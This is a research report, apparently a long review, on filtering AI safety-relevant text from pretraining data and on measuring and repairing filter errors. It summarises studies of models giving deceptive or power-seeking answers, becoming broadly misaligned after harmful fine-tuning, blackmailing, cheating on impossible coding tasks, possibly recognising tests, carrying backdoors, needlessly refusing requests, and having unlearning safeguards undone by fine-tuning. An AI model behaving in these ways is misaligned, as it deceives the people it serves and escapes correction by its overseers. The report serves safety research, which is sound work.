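The model trained on negative documents throughout ended up better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct, as in the experiments with toxic text. But this comparison is less well controlled than the others, because that model had a separate pretraining run with its data in a different order, while the late-stage models started from the unfiltered model's pretraining checkpoint. The damage lasted in the better-controlled comparisons, so misses late in training deserve the most concern.

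Post-training also weakened good dispositions. The model that saw positive documents only in the final stage gave misaligned answers 1% of the time before post-training and 9% to 15% of the time after it. Tice and colleagues think the safety conversations matched the test poorly, because they mostly cover toxic content and requests for dangerous help, while the test scenarios concern deception and power-seeking. Post-training that covers deception and power-seeking might repair more. OLMo 3 7B, the open model whose post-training they largely copied, gave misaligned answers only 13% to 15% of the time, but its lower rate could be due to its greater capability or its reinforcement learning.

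Adding positive documents at the end is a repair that takes little extra training, since the final stage added only about 0.2% to the tokens in pretraining and midtraining. With the "AI assistant" instruction, it cut the misaligned rate after post-training from 41% to 14%, a much larger drop than filtering produced. On the textbook scenarios, which had no matching documents, the rate fell from 39% to 14%. The model averaged 47% on general capability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

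Fine-tuning a model for another purpose sometimes undoes repairs made in post-training. To test for this, Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed roughly the same, which suggests that post-training had done more than hide what the models learned in pretraining.

This was a mild test, though, because the multiple-choice questions came from the models' own midtraining data and the Python exercises came from the same collection as the post-training data. Harmful fine-tuning had a much larger effect. When Tice and colleagues trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix gave consistent protection.

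### Effects outside the test scenarios

These results come mainly from two-option scenarios. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a wider range of behaviour on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models.

The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of the negative documents that Tice and colleagues had published (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of positive ones. They left the third unchanged. They then gave all three the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. This stage included no safety training, which could have masked or amplified the documents' effect.

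On the two-option scenarios, the positive version did best and the negative version worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and even smaller on the textbook scenarios.

The pattern did not hold in the seven chat tests, which included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, and willingness to blackmail. The positive and negative versions scored similarly on five tests. The positive version did better on the blackmail test, and the negative version did better on concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version that had skipped the documents.

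The agent tests measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. Each version did well on some tests and badly on others, and their average scores did not differ significantly. Outside the scenarios, the amount of reinforcement learning affected the results more than the documents did.

This is fairly reassuring for a developer worried about misses. The negative version trained on 230,000 hostile documents immediately before post-training and showed no consistent harm in realistic tests. That is roughly a thousand times the few hundred misses discussed earlier.

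The similar scores could have less reassuring explanations. OpenAI notes that training on documents about AI safety may help a model recognise when it is being tested. In that case, the negative version could behave well in tests and worse elsewhere. All three versions also reasoned before answering, which may have hidden differences between them. In Kaplan's fine-tuning experiment, switching reasoning on hid most of the change in disposition.

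The two studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why their results diverge:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained for the experiment | About the size of o4-mini, already pretrained |
| Synthetic documents | About 1% of the data throughout, or 500 million tokens late, mixed with other text | About 340 million tokens before post-training, with no other text |
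| Later training | Fine-tuning and DPO, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety examples |
| Tests | Mainly two-option scenarios, answered without reasoning | The same scenarios, plus chat and agent tests, answered after reasoning |
| Filtered model | Yes | No |

The results from Tice and colleagues don't show whether reinforcement learning would have erased the remaining differences, or whether those differences would matter in real use. OpenAI's results don't show whether hostile text has a deeper effect when it is spread throughout pretraining, or whether 340 million tokens was enough for a model of that size. They also can't show what a filter would achieve, because all three versions had already trained on whatever text about AI was in their pretraining data.

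One way to narrow this down would be to give the filtered and unfiltered models from Tice and colleagues the kind of reasoning training that OpenAI used, and then run the chat tests on them. (Tice and colleagues consider their models too weak for realistic agent tests.)

Neither study covers planted backdoors, which can survive clean post-training.

### Missed hazardous knowledge

Refusal training changes when a model uses its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. Unlearning methods try to disrupt the knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which adds small sets of trainable parameters at several layers of a finished model. They trained these parameters to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to make it perpendicular to the original activity on hazardous text. The change on hazardous text scrambles the information that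 later layers depend on.

Before any tampering, circuit breaking on unfiltered models worked about as well as filtering. On WMDP-Bio, where lower scores are better, the unfiltered models with circuit breaking did slightly better than filtered models on the multiple-choice version and slightly worse on the cloze version. A developer who ran only these tests might conclude that circuit breaking had fully repaired the effects of missed documents.

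O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that they used as harmless training data. The circuit-broken models' scores on hazardous biology rapidly rose again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Circuit breaking probably failed because it had only blocked the use of knowledge that was still in the parameters, and almost any further training can disturb such a block. A filtered model has little hidden knowledge to recover. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore undo the circuit breaking by accident.

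Deliberate attacks show the same difference. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on papers about the target subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as those with post-training safeguards. An attack still took little compute, about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text is harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

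Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random direction. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model trained with medical tokens hidden from the loss needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the one trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many.

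The RMU model started with by far the highest loss on medical text, but its loss dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Testing a model right after unlearning is therefore a poor way to predict how long the effect will last.

Missed text may explain why document filtering did so much worse than token filtering here. The medical passages that the document filter left in would have given the model a head start when it later trained on medical papers, even though its exam scores were close to chance. If this explanation is right, misses can make a filter's protection easier to undo without raising the model's test scores. Rathi and Radford didn't test this explanation directly, and the filtering methods also differ in other ways.

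Unlearning is still useful on top of filtering. Adding circuit breaking made a filtered model more resistant to prompts containing 16 example questions and answers, and to attacks on its internal activity. It also impaired the model's use of hazardous abstracts placed in the prompt, which filtering alone can't prevent. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

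How much this fragility matters depends on who controls the parameters. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict fine-tuning and run classifiers on users' messages and the model's answers, so unlearning or refusal training may be an adequate repair. Once a company has released the parameters, it can't recall the copies.

The only complete repair is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any of the missed documents. In a set-up like that of O'Brien and colleagues, this means repeating about a tenth of the training if the missed documents were all in the midtraining data. If they were spread through pretraining, it means restarting training from the beginning.

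### Gaps left by over-removal

Filtered knowledge is hard for an attacker to restore, and for the same reason a mistaken removal could be hard for the developer to undo. Even after attack fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered one, so fine-tuning on that scale would not fully repair a gap in a subject that users need.

However, the developer is in a much better position than the attacker. The attacker has to find suitable text, while the developer can keep a copy of everything the filter removed. The developer can also add the text during midtraining, at a higher learning rate and mixed with other data, and do post-training afterwards.

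In the earlier example, a filter wrongly removed 45,000 pages about treating poisoning, or 54 million tokens at 1,200 tokens per page. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on them twice would take about 12 GPU-hours at the training speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks. Restoring all 10 million wrongly removed documents in that example would add only about 1% to the training tokens.

If the model has already gone through post-training, the developer should probably repeat that stage too, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals. In Tice and colleagues' set-up, the main fine-tuning stage used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used before it.

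Sorting the removed text will probably be the larger expense. The filter in that example removed 98,000 harmful documents along with the 10 million harmless ones. Restoring everything would undo the filter, and pages about treating poisoning are among the hardest to separate from pages about causing it. A harmful document restored by mistake would also enter training late, when it may have more influence. The developer therefore needs a more accurate scorer for the repair than for the original filter, though the new scorer only has to process the removed documents.

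Rathi and Radford also think adding data back is practical. They report that most of the gains from filtering come early, and infer that a developer could retrain a filtered model on the removed subject fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. A company could then offer the public the filtered model and give trusted users a version retrained on the subject, without pretraining two models.

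Their fine-tuning experiments suggest that as models grow, both the repair and the attack require less compute as a share of pretraining compute. But the experiments measured how well models predict medical text, and recovering the ability to give correct medical answers could take more training.

Supplying the missing text in the prompt avoids retraining. The filtered models did well when they had the relevant abstract, so a search tool or a database could fill many gaps in their knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

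This works best for looking up facts. The questions in that test were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so good scores don't show that a filtered model can compare several papers or find an error in one. Models trained with token filtering may have more trouble. Rathi and Radford found that theirs almost always misused medical terms that appeared in the prompt. A model that never learned that an antidote exists may also not look for one.

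### Weakened handling of harm

Removing harmless text about harm can also make a model worse at recognising and responding to harmful requests. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* is an example, since its training data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. After post-training, it still gave misaligned answers about 30% of the time.

Adding positive documents in the final stage cut this by more than half, to between 12% and 15% depending on the instruction. This did not require restoring the removed text. The added documents resemble the refusal dialogues that helped in the experiment by Maini and colleagues, but they also closely match the test scenarios, which probably inflated the result.

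Post-training alone has a weaker record. After it, the most heavily filtered model that Longpre and colleagues trained was poor at detecting toxicity, and Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model refused requests needlessly.

It's also unclear how long this kind of repair lasts. O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of Maini and colleagues' filtered model and found that these variants did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The variants were also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behaviour.

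A simpler repair would be to put back the harmless documents about harm, such as histories of persecution and guidance for clinicians, near the end of pretraining. This would need no synthetic text and would also fill gaps in the model's knowledge. No published work seems to compare this with adding refusal dialogues.

### The four cases compared

The costs below exclude the work of finding the error, and the ratings of the evidence are rough judgements.

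| Error and its effect | Repair | Cost | Durability | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss that shapes a disposition | Positive documents late in pretraining, followed by post-training | About 0.2% more training tokens, plus writing the documents | Lasted through mild, harmless fine-tuning but not harmful fine-tuning | Moderate. Tice and colleagues used single runs, and OpenAI found no consistent effect in chat and agent tests |
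| Miss that adds hazardous knowledge | Refusal training or unlearning to suppress it, or retraining to remove it | Low for suppression, and up to the full cost of pretraining for removal | Suppression is fragile, and harmless fine-tuning undid circuit breaking | Fairly strong for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, though on stand-ins for dangerous knowledge |
| Over-removal that leaves a knowledge gap | Adding the removed text back, or supplying it in the prompt | Little compute for adding it back, but careful sorting. Text in the prompt has a cost at each use | Probably lasting if the model trains on the text, otherwise only while the text is in the prompt | Moderate for looking up facts, weak for adding text back |
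| Over-removal that weakens the handling of harm | Positive documents, refusal dialogues or rewritten text, followed by post-training | Similar to the cost for a disposition | Uncertain, with mixed results under attack | Weak to moderate, from a few models and tests close to the added text |

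## How to measure the cost of each error

A developer who has counted a filter's misses and over-removals still doesn't know what they cost. A missed document costs whatever harm it adds to the trained model, and a wrongly removed one costs whatever usefulness the model loses. Let H(D) be a model's score on a test of harmful behaviour after training on corpus D, and U(D) its score on a test of usefulness. The average costs are then:

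- cost of a miss = [H(D plus m harmful documents) − H(D)] / m
- cost of an over-removal = [U(D) − U(D minus k harmless documents)] / k

Neither formula includes the scorer's accuracy, and an accurate scorer can still be a poor guide to both costs. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too. They then compared different methods of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, training 12 models for each method. One method ranked examples with WildGuard, a harm classifier, and another used influence scores, which estimate how much each example changes the model's behaviour.

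| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |

All of these examples were harmful, so every removal was correct by the label. Yet removing 1,180 of them could lower the misalignment rate by 5 points or raise it by almost 10. In a separate test with equal amounts of good and bad advice, filtering by influence scores worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard, even though WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the influence scores.

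The harm from a missed document also depends on how many harmful documents are already in the training data. A random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as all of it, so in that range one more harmful example added little or no misalignment. These results come from fine-tuning, where harmful text makes up far more of the data than it does in pretraining.

### Paired runs at several thresholds

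The most direct method is to train models that differ only in the filter's threshold, as Chen and colleagues did, and compare their scores on harmful and harmless subjects. This measures the effect of the developer's choice of threshold, including the effect of any clustering in the scorer's errors.

But it can't show how much of that effect comes from each error. In the invented corpus of 10,000 documents, a lower threshold removed 45 more harmful documents and 388 more harmless ones. If the model then knew less about weapons, losing either group could be the cause, because ordinary chemistry also helps a model answer questions about nerve agents.

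### Returning harmful documents

A developer can isolate the cost of misses by adding a known number of harmful documents to a filtered corpus. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a way to run this kind of experiment without repeating all of pretraining in *Rewriting History*. They start from a saved checkpoint of OLMo 2, swap selected documents in the next stretch of training data, and repeat only that stretch. Everything else stays the same, including the order of the other documents.

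In one experiment, researchers moved documents that mention both halves of a fact (such as "Paris" and "France") to an earlier stretch of training, and the model learned more of those facts early. In another, they replaced such documents with unrelated ones, and the model learned fewer of the facts. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, which suggests that the swapped documents caused the difference.

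For a harm filter, the steps would be:

1. Collect documents that the filter really missed. Obvious examples that it would have caught may have a different effect.
2. Take a checkpoint of the filtered model and prepare several versions of the next stretch of data, with 0, 250, 2,500 and 25,000 of these documents in place of harmless text of the same length.
3. Train on each version several times, then test the model on the subject of the documents and on unrelated subjects.
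4. Plot harm against the number of documents. The slope at any point is the cost of one more miss.

The effect of missed documents is hard to measure directly because the dose is so small. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced at least 0.5% of the documents in a stretch, while the 2,000 misses in the billion-document example are 0.0002% of the corpus. A developer would probably have to measure larger doses and extrapolate downwards, and the result would depend on the curve they assumed. The curve was steepest near zero for unsafe images but nearly flat there for harmful medical advice.

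An error's effect also depends on when in training it occurs. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a data change relative to a checkpoint, a mix of other data and the amount of training left. Most of the stretches that Nadkarni and colleagues repeated came very early in pretraining. An effect measured that early could be different in midtraining, and later text might also erase it.

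### Removing only harmless documents

To measure how over-removal affects a model, the developer has people or a strong model label the documents that score between two candidate thresholds. The developer then trains one model with only the harmless ones removed and another with the same amount of harmless text removed at random. Any difference between the models comes from lost coverage rather than lost volume.

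Four runs can separate the errors completely:

| Documents between the two thresholds | Harmless ones kept | Harmless ones removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful ones kept | Same as the higher threshold | Over-removals only |
| Harmful ones removed | Fewer misses, no over-removals | Same as the lower threshold |

An ordinary paired run compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one. With all four cells, the developer can also check whether the effects of the two errors are additive. They may not be, because a model trained without the harmless chemistry may learn less from the harmful documents that remain.

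### The label-flipping experiment

Rathi and Radford came closest to measuring the cost of errors in a pretraining filter. They took the labels from their best token classifier, flipped each one with a fixed probability, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. If it is right with probability a and they flip a share r of its labels, the new error rate is

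error rate = 1 − a × (1 − r) − r × (1 − a)

With a = 0.89 this is 0.11 + 0.78r, so flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%.

They measured effectiveness by the compute slowdown on medical text, as in their main comparison of filters. Small increases in the error rate reduced the slowdown sharply, and further increases had less and less effect. Some levelling off is inevitable, because flipping 50% of the labels would make them random.

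The experiment can't measure the effect of each error separately because it flips labels in both directions. Suppose the classifier flags 10 of every 100 tokens. A 5% flip rate then puts back 0.5 medical tokens and removes 4.5 harmless ones. The model learns medicine from the returned tokens, which reduces the slowdown. It also learns less about language in general because of the removed tokens, which could increase the slowdown a little. The published curve combines these effects, though misses probably account for most of the fall in the slowdown.

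A one-directional version would use two sets of models. In the first, the developer relabels flagged tokens as unflagged, at rates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and measures the gain in medical ability. In the second, the developer relabels the same numbers of unflagged tokens as flagged and measures the loss in biology and general text. A few models with both changes would show whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

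Random flips also differ from real errors. They return a little medical text to every document, whereas a real scorer may miss whole documents in one language. They also remove harmless tokens evenly, which hardly reduces coverage, so the second set of models would understate the harm from over-removal. The developer should therefore repeat both sets with flips concentrated near the threshold or in particular subjects. Even then, the curve for misses would start from the errors the classifier already makes. Measuring the effect of the first misses would require a smaller corpus with better labels.

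Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. *DETER* uses a classifier both to filter out a subject and to train the model against it, but leaves open how sensitive the method is to false positives and missed subdomains.

### Small proxy models

These designs need many training runs, which most developers can afford only with small models. Results from a small model may not lead to the same choice as results from a large one.

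In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For any two corpora, the one that gave better results at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolate from several sizes did no better for the same compute. These corpora came from different sources and had different quality filters, so corpora that differ only in the threshold of one harm filter would probably be harder to tell apart.

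The training settings can also reverse a result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one corpus, and a slight increase in the learning rate changed which version came out ahead. They explain this with an approximation for one training step. If η is the learning rate, g_train and g_test are the gradients (the directions in which the loss rises fastest) on the training and test text, and C is the curvature of the test loss, then

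change in test loss ≈ −η × (g_test · g_train) + (η² / 2) × (g_trainᵀ C g_train)

The first term measures how much training on this text also improves predictions of the test text. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate and can change how the datasets rank. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between the small models' results and those of carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models rose above 0.95.

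Small models are better at ranking datasets by prediction loss than at estimating the size of a cost. They may also lack the behaviour being measured. Rathi and Radford tried medical exam questions on their smaller models and found that even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had worked. Small models are therefore best for ruling out bad filters before a developer measures the cost of a good one on a larger model.

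### Influence estimates

An influence estimate predicts how one training document changes one output, without retraining. The ideal measurement would leave the document out, train again and compare, but that takes a full training run per document. Influence functions approximate it from the finished model:

influence of document z on output q = g_qᵀ C⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on the document, and g_q is the gradient of the loss on the output. C is now the curvature of the training loss, and it corrects for the model's parameters moving more easily in some directions than in others. C is far too large to compute exactly, so all practical methods approximate it. A large positive value for the whole expression means that the document probably made the output more likely.

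In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether three such methods could find the training sentences that support a fact or a grammatical pattern. They first confirmed that a model retrained without those sentences no longer learned the fact or pattern. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were correct for one grammatical pattern, but at most 35% were correct for facts. With the most consistent method and models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two halves, such as Paris without France.

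The tests used small models with a single training run each, and some of the sentences that didn't state the fact may have helped the model indirectly. But if most of a method's top-ranked sentences don't state a harmless fact, the method is a weak basis for estimating the harm from missed documents about hazardous facts.

Individual influence scores can also understate the combined effect of the documents a filter misses when those documents repeat the same fact. If 100 documents state a fact, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero, even though leaving out all 100 removes the fact. Matlin and colleagues make the general point that summed document scores do not equal the effect of a group.

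The clearest pretraining test for safety-relevant behaviour concerns toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) ranked a billion tokens of web text by influence on toxic output, removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained a 160-million-parameter model. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Many high-ranking documents contained common words unrelated to toxicity.

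Scoring individual tokens and subtracting their influence on harmless output worked much better. Coalson and colleagues used this method to select 2% of tokens and trained models to avoid them, which reduced toxicity up to tenfold. This result doesn't measure the harm of leaving those tokens in, because they trained the models against the tokens instead of just skipping them during training.

Other recent work does not include pretraining experiments. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces harmful compliance to examples in post-training data and checks the result by retraining a 7-billion-parameter model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) finds web documents that activate features linked to misalignment, but does not test adding or removing them in pretraining because that would have exceeded the computing budget. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*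 (2026) notes that influence estimates sometimes correspond only weakly to the effects of filtering.

Compute also limits the use of influence estimates. With a small proxy model and other shortcuts, Coalson and colleagues scored a billion tokens in 7.5 hours on one GPU. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 7,500 GPU-hours, about 15 times as many as the harm scorer that Minder and colleagues used. Influence estimates are more useful for choosing a few thousand documents to return or remove in a retraining experiment.

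### Effects too small or too rare to detect

Every one of these designs compares noisy scores. If each score has a standard error of σ and the real difference is δ, the number of runs needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

runs per group = 16 × (σ / δ)²

If the uncertainties of 0.4 points that Chen and colleagues report are standard errors, a single pair of runs would reliably detect a difference of 1.6 points. In the earlier example, a model that had lost half its knowledge of poisoning dropped only 0.2 points on a general test. Detecting that drop would take about 64 times as much evidence, from more runs, more test questions or both. Over-removal could therefore cause many small losses without a significant drop in a paired run.

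Variation between training runs can be even larger. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a one-point effect takes about 64 runs per group. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training with the same data in the same order. They attribute the difference to how the work is split across GPUs.

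A developer can improve the resolution without more training:

- A test confined to the subjects near the threshold makes the effect larger, as with the 400 questions on poisoning.
- Comparing two models question by question removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. If the models differ on 10% of 4,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give about 1.1 points at 50% accuracy.
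- The probability that a model gives to the right answer can change before the answer does. Magnusson and colleagues found that such measures predicted the better corpus at least as well as accuracy did in small models.

These methods don't help much with rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding nothing. Behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger is even harder to find, because prompts without the trigger won't reveal it. In an experiment that puts documents back into the training data, the developer knows what those documents contain and can test for exactly that, but the result covers only the triggers the developer thought to include.

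### Auditing what the filter kept

To turn the cost of one miss into a total, a developer needs to know how many harmful documents remain. Suppose the goal is to show that a billion kept documents include fewer than 250 harmful ones. At 250, the chance that a random document is harmful is p = 0.00000025. The chance of finding none among n random documents is (1 − p)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when

n = ln(20) / p ≈ 12 million

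The developer therefore has to read about 12 million random documents and find no harmful ones to be 95% confident. Any that do turn up make the audit longer:

| Harmful documents found | Random documents needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 million |
| 1 | 19 million |
| 2 | 25 million |

A good filter could fail this audit. If it leaves only 100 harmful documents, well within the limit, a sample of 12 million documents has a 70% chance of including at least one of them.

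At a minute per document, people would need 200,000 hours to read 12 million documents, so a language model would have to do most of the reading. If the model wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, people still have 12,000 to check. Any harmful documents the model misses would make the result look better than it is.

Sampling kept documents near the threshold finds misses much faster, because documents that almost scored high enough for removal are more likely to be harmful. If 10 million kept documents are near the threshold, reading 150,000 of them at random and finding none harmful would show that fewer than 200 of the 10 million are harmful. Sampling near the threshold is also the quickest way to collect real misses for a retraining experiment.

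But the total stays below 250 only if the other 990 million documents include fewer than 50 harmful ones, and the developer would need a random sample of about 59 million documents to show that. The developer can avoid such a large sample only by assuming that low-scoring documents are safe. That assumption fails for text in languages the scorer handles badly and for planted documents written to score low. Some of the sample should therefore come from low-scoring text in each language and format, and from documents that a differently built scorer ranks as harmful.

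Testing recall directly takes far fewer documents. If the original corpus had 100,000 harmful documents, missing fewer than 250 means a recall above 99.75%. A filter that catches all of 1,200 known harmful documents meets that standard with 95% confidence, provided they are a random sample of the harmful documents in the corpus. But developers collect such documents through searches, existing classifiers or synthetic generation, so the test can overstate recall, as with the blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used.

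## Choosing a threshold from the costs

If a developer has measured both costs and found that one miss does as much damage as c over-removals, the ratio c determines the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for any choice between two options whose errors have unequal costs.

### The cost-ratio rule

Take a document that has probability p of being harmful, and let one over-removal cost 1.

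- If the filter removes the document, the cost is 1 − p on average.
- If the filter keeps it, the cost is p × c on average.

Removal is cheaper when p × c is greater than 1 − p, so the rule is:

remove the document if p > 1 / (1 + c)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold is 1%, and the filter should remove even a document that has a 98% chance of being harmless. The base rate and the quality of the scorer affect only how many documents end up above the threshold, not the threshold itself.

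Elkan recommends measuring all gains and losses from a single baseline, because it is easy to mix baselines by mistake and end up with contradictory costs. For a filter, a natural baseline is the corpus without the document. Keeping a harmful document then costs h, keeping a harmless one gains u, and removing either has no effect, so c is h / u.

This way of counting also shows what replacement text does to the threshold. If the developer replaces each removed document with text worth v, the rule becomes:

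remove the document if p > (u − v) / (u + h)

With h = 9 and u = 1, the threshold is 10% if the removed text isn't replaced and 1% if it is replaced with text worth 0.9. A common kind of web page is easy to replace, so the developer can remove it on slight suspicion. A rare clinical page is worth more than the ordinary page that would replace it, so it should have a higher threshold.

The harm can also vary between documents. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank should refuse a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one. Similarly, a page that might contain a complete synthesis route justifies a lower threshold than one that might contain an insult.

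### Published thresholds read backwards

Solving the rule for c gives the cost ratio that a threshold implies:

c = (1 − threshold) / threshold

O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier threshold of 0.0105 for their stricter two-stage filter, which implies that missing a harmful document is about 94 times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one. Their permissive threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939, which implies that wrongly removing a chemistry page is about 15 times as bad as leaving in a page about weapons.

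Presumably none of these researchers hold such views. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105 based on the share of documents it removed, and Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 based on its test results.

Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold with the best F1 score, which also implies a cost ratio. F1 is twice the number of harmful documents removed, divided by the sum of the number of documents removed and the number of harmful documents in the corpus. Removing one more document, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is above half the current F1. Their token classifier had an F1 of 0.894, which implies a probability threshold of about 0.45 and a cost ratio of about 1.2. A poor scorer with a best F1 of 0.1 would have an implied ratio of 19. Maximising F1 therefore makes the assumed cost of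 a miss depend on how good the scorer is, even though a missed document does the same damage whichever scorer missed it.

### Correcting for the base rate

The implied ratios are only illustrations because a score between 0 and 1 need not be a probability. For example, Stranisci and colleagues had to clip the Dolma classifier's raw values to fit that range. Even a score that was an accurate probability on the classifier's training data would usually be too high on the corpus, because developers train classifiers on data with a much larger share of harmful examples than the corpus has.

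Elkan proves how to correct a probability for a new base rate. The correction is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p):

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in the corpus / odds of harm in the training data)

In the training data for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, 67,517 of 198,184 documents (34%) were on target. The classifier processed only documents that the blocklist had flagged, so the relevant base rate is the share of flagged documents that were on target. That share was about 11.7% if 1% of the whole corpus was on target, as assumed earlier, and about 1.2% if 0.1% of the corpus was.

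| Classifier threshold | Uncorrected | 11.7% of flagged documents on target | 1.2% of flagged documents on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0105 | p = 1.05%, c = 94 | p = 0.27%, c = 370 | p = 0.024%, c = 4,100 |
| 0.5 | p = 50%, c = 1 | p = 20%, c = 4 | p = 2.2%, c = 44 |

The correction can reverse which error a threshold implies is worse. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of their classifier's training data was harmful. If it was half, and 0.1% of the corpus was harmful, a score of 0.939 would mean a 1.5% probability of harm, and the implied cost ratio would be 65 instead of 1/15.

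The proof assumes that harmful documents look the same in the classifier's training data as in the corpus, and that harmless ones do too. That is unlikely here, since the training data was mostly scientific papers and rewrites of them. O'Brien and colleagues also flagged a long document if any of its chunks passed the threshold. This amounts to scoring the document by its highest chunk score, which is not the probability that the document is harmful.

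Measuring the probability directly is safer. Elkan suggests this for classifiers whose scores are too extreme but still rank examples correctly. The developer labels a random sample of corpus documents from each band of scores, estimates what share of each band is harmful, and removes the bands where that share exceeds 1 / (1 + c). In the audit by Minder and colleagues, a stronger model judged about 15% of the sampled documents with a score of 3 to be harmful, so removing that band is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 5.7 times as bad as an over-removal.

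Finding the threshold this way takes many labels when c is large. If c is 1,000, the developer needs to find the band where one document in a thousand is harmful. A sample of 10,000 documents from that band would contain about 10 harmful ones, give or take three.

### When the cost of a miss changes

The rule assumes that every miss adds the same amount of harm, however many other harmful documents remain. The table gives three invented settings for a filter on the corpus of a billion documents, of which 100,000 are harmful. The middle setting is the one used in the earlier example.

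| Setting | Misses | Over-removals |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Middle | 2,000 | 10 million |
| Strict | 100 | 80 million |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting prevents 8,000 misses but wrongly removes 9 million more documents, so it is worthwhile if c exceeds 1,125. Moving from the middle to the strict setting prevents only 1,900 more misses and wrongly removes another 70 million documents, so it is worthwhile if c exceeds about 36,800. If costs add up, the middle setting is the best of the three when c is between those two values.

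The answer changes if harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of misses. The next table shows how much of the lenient setting's harm each move would eliminate under four dose-response curves.

| How harm grows with misses | Lenient to middle | Middle to strict |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 80% | 19% |
| With the square root (steepest near zero) | 55% | 35% |
| With the square (nearly flat near zero) | 96% | 4% |
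| Not at all below 250, then all at once | 0% | 100% |

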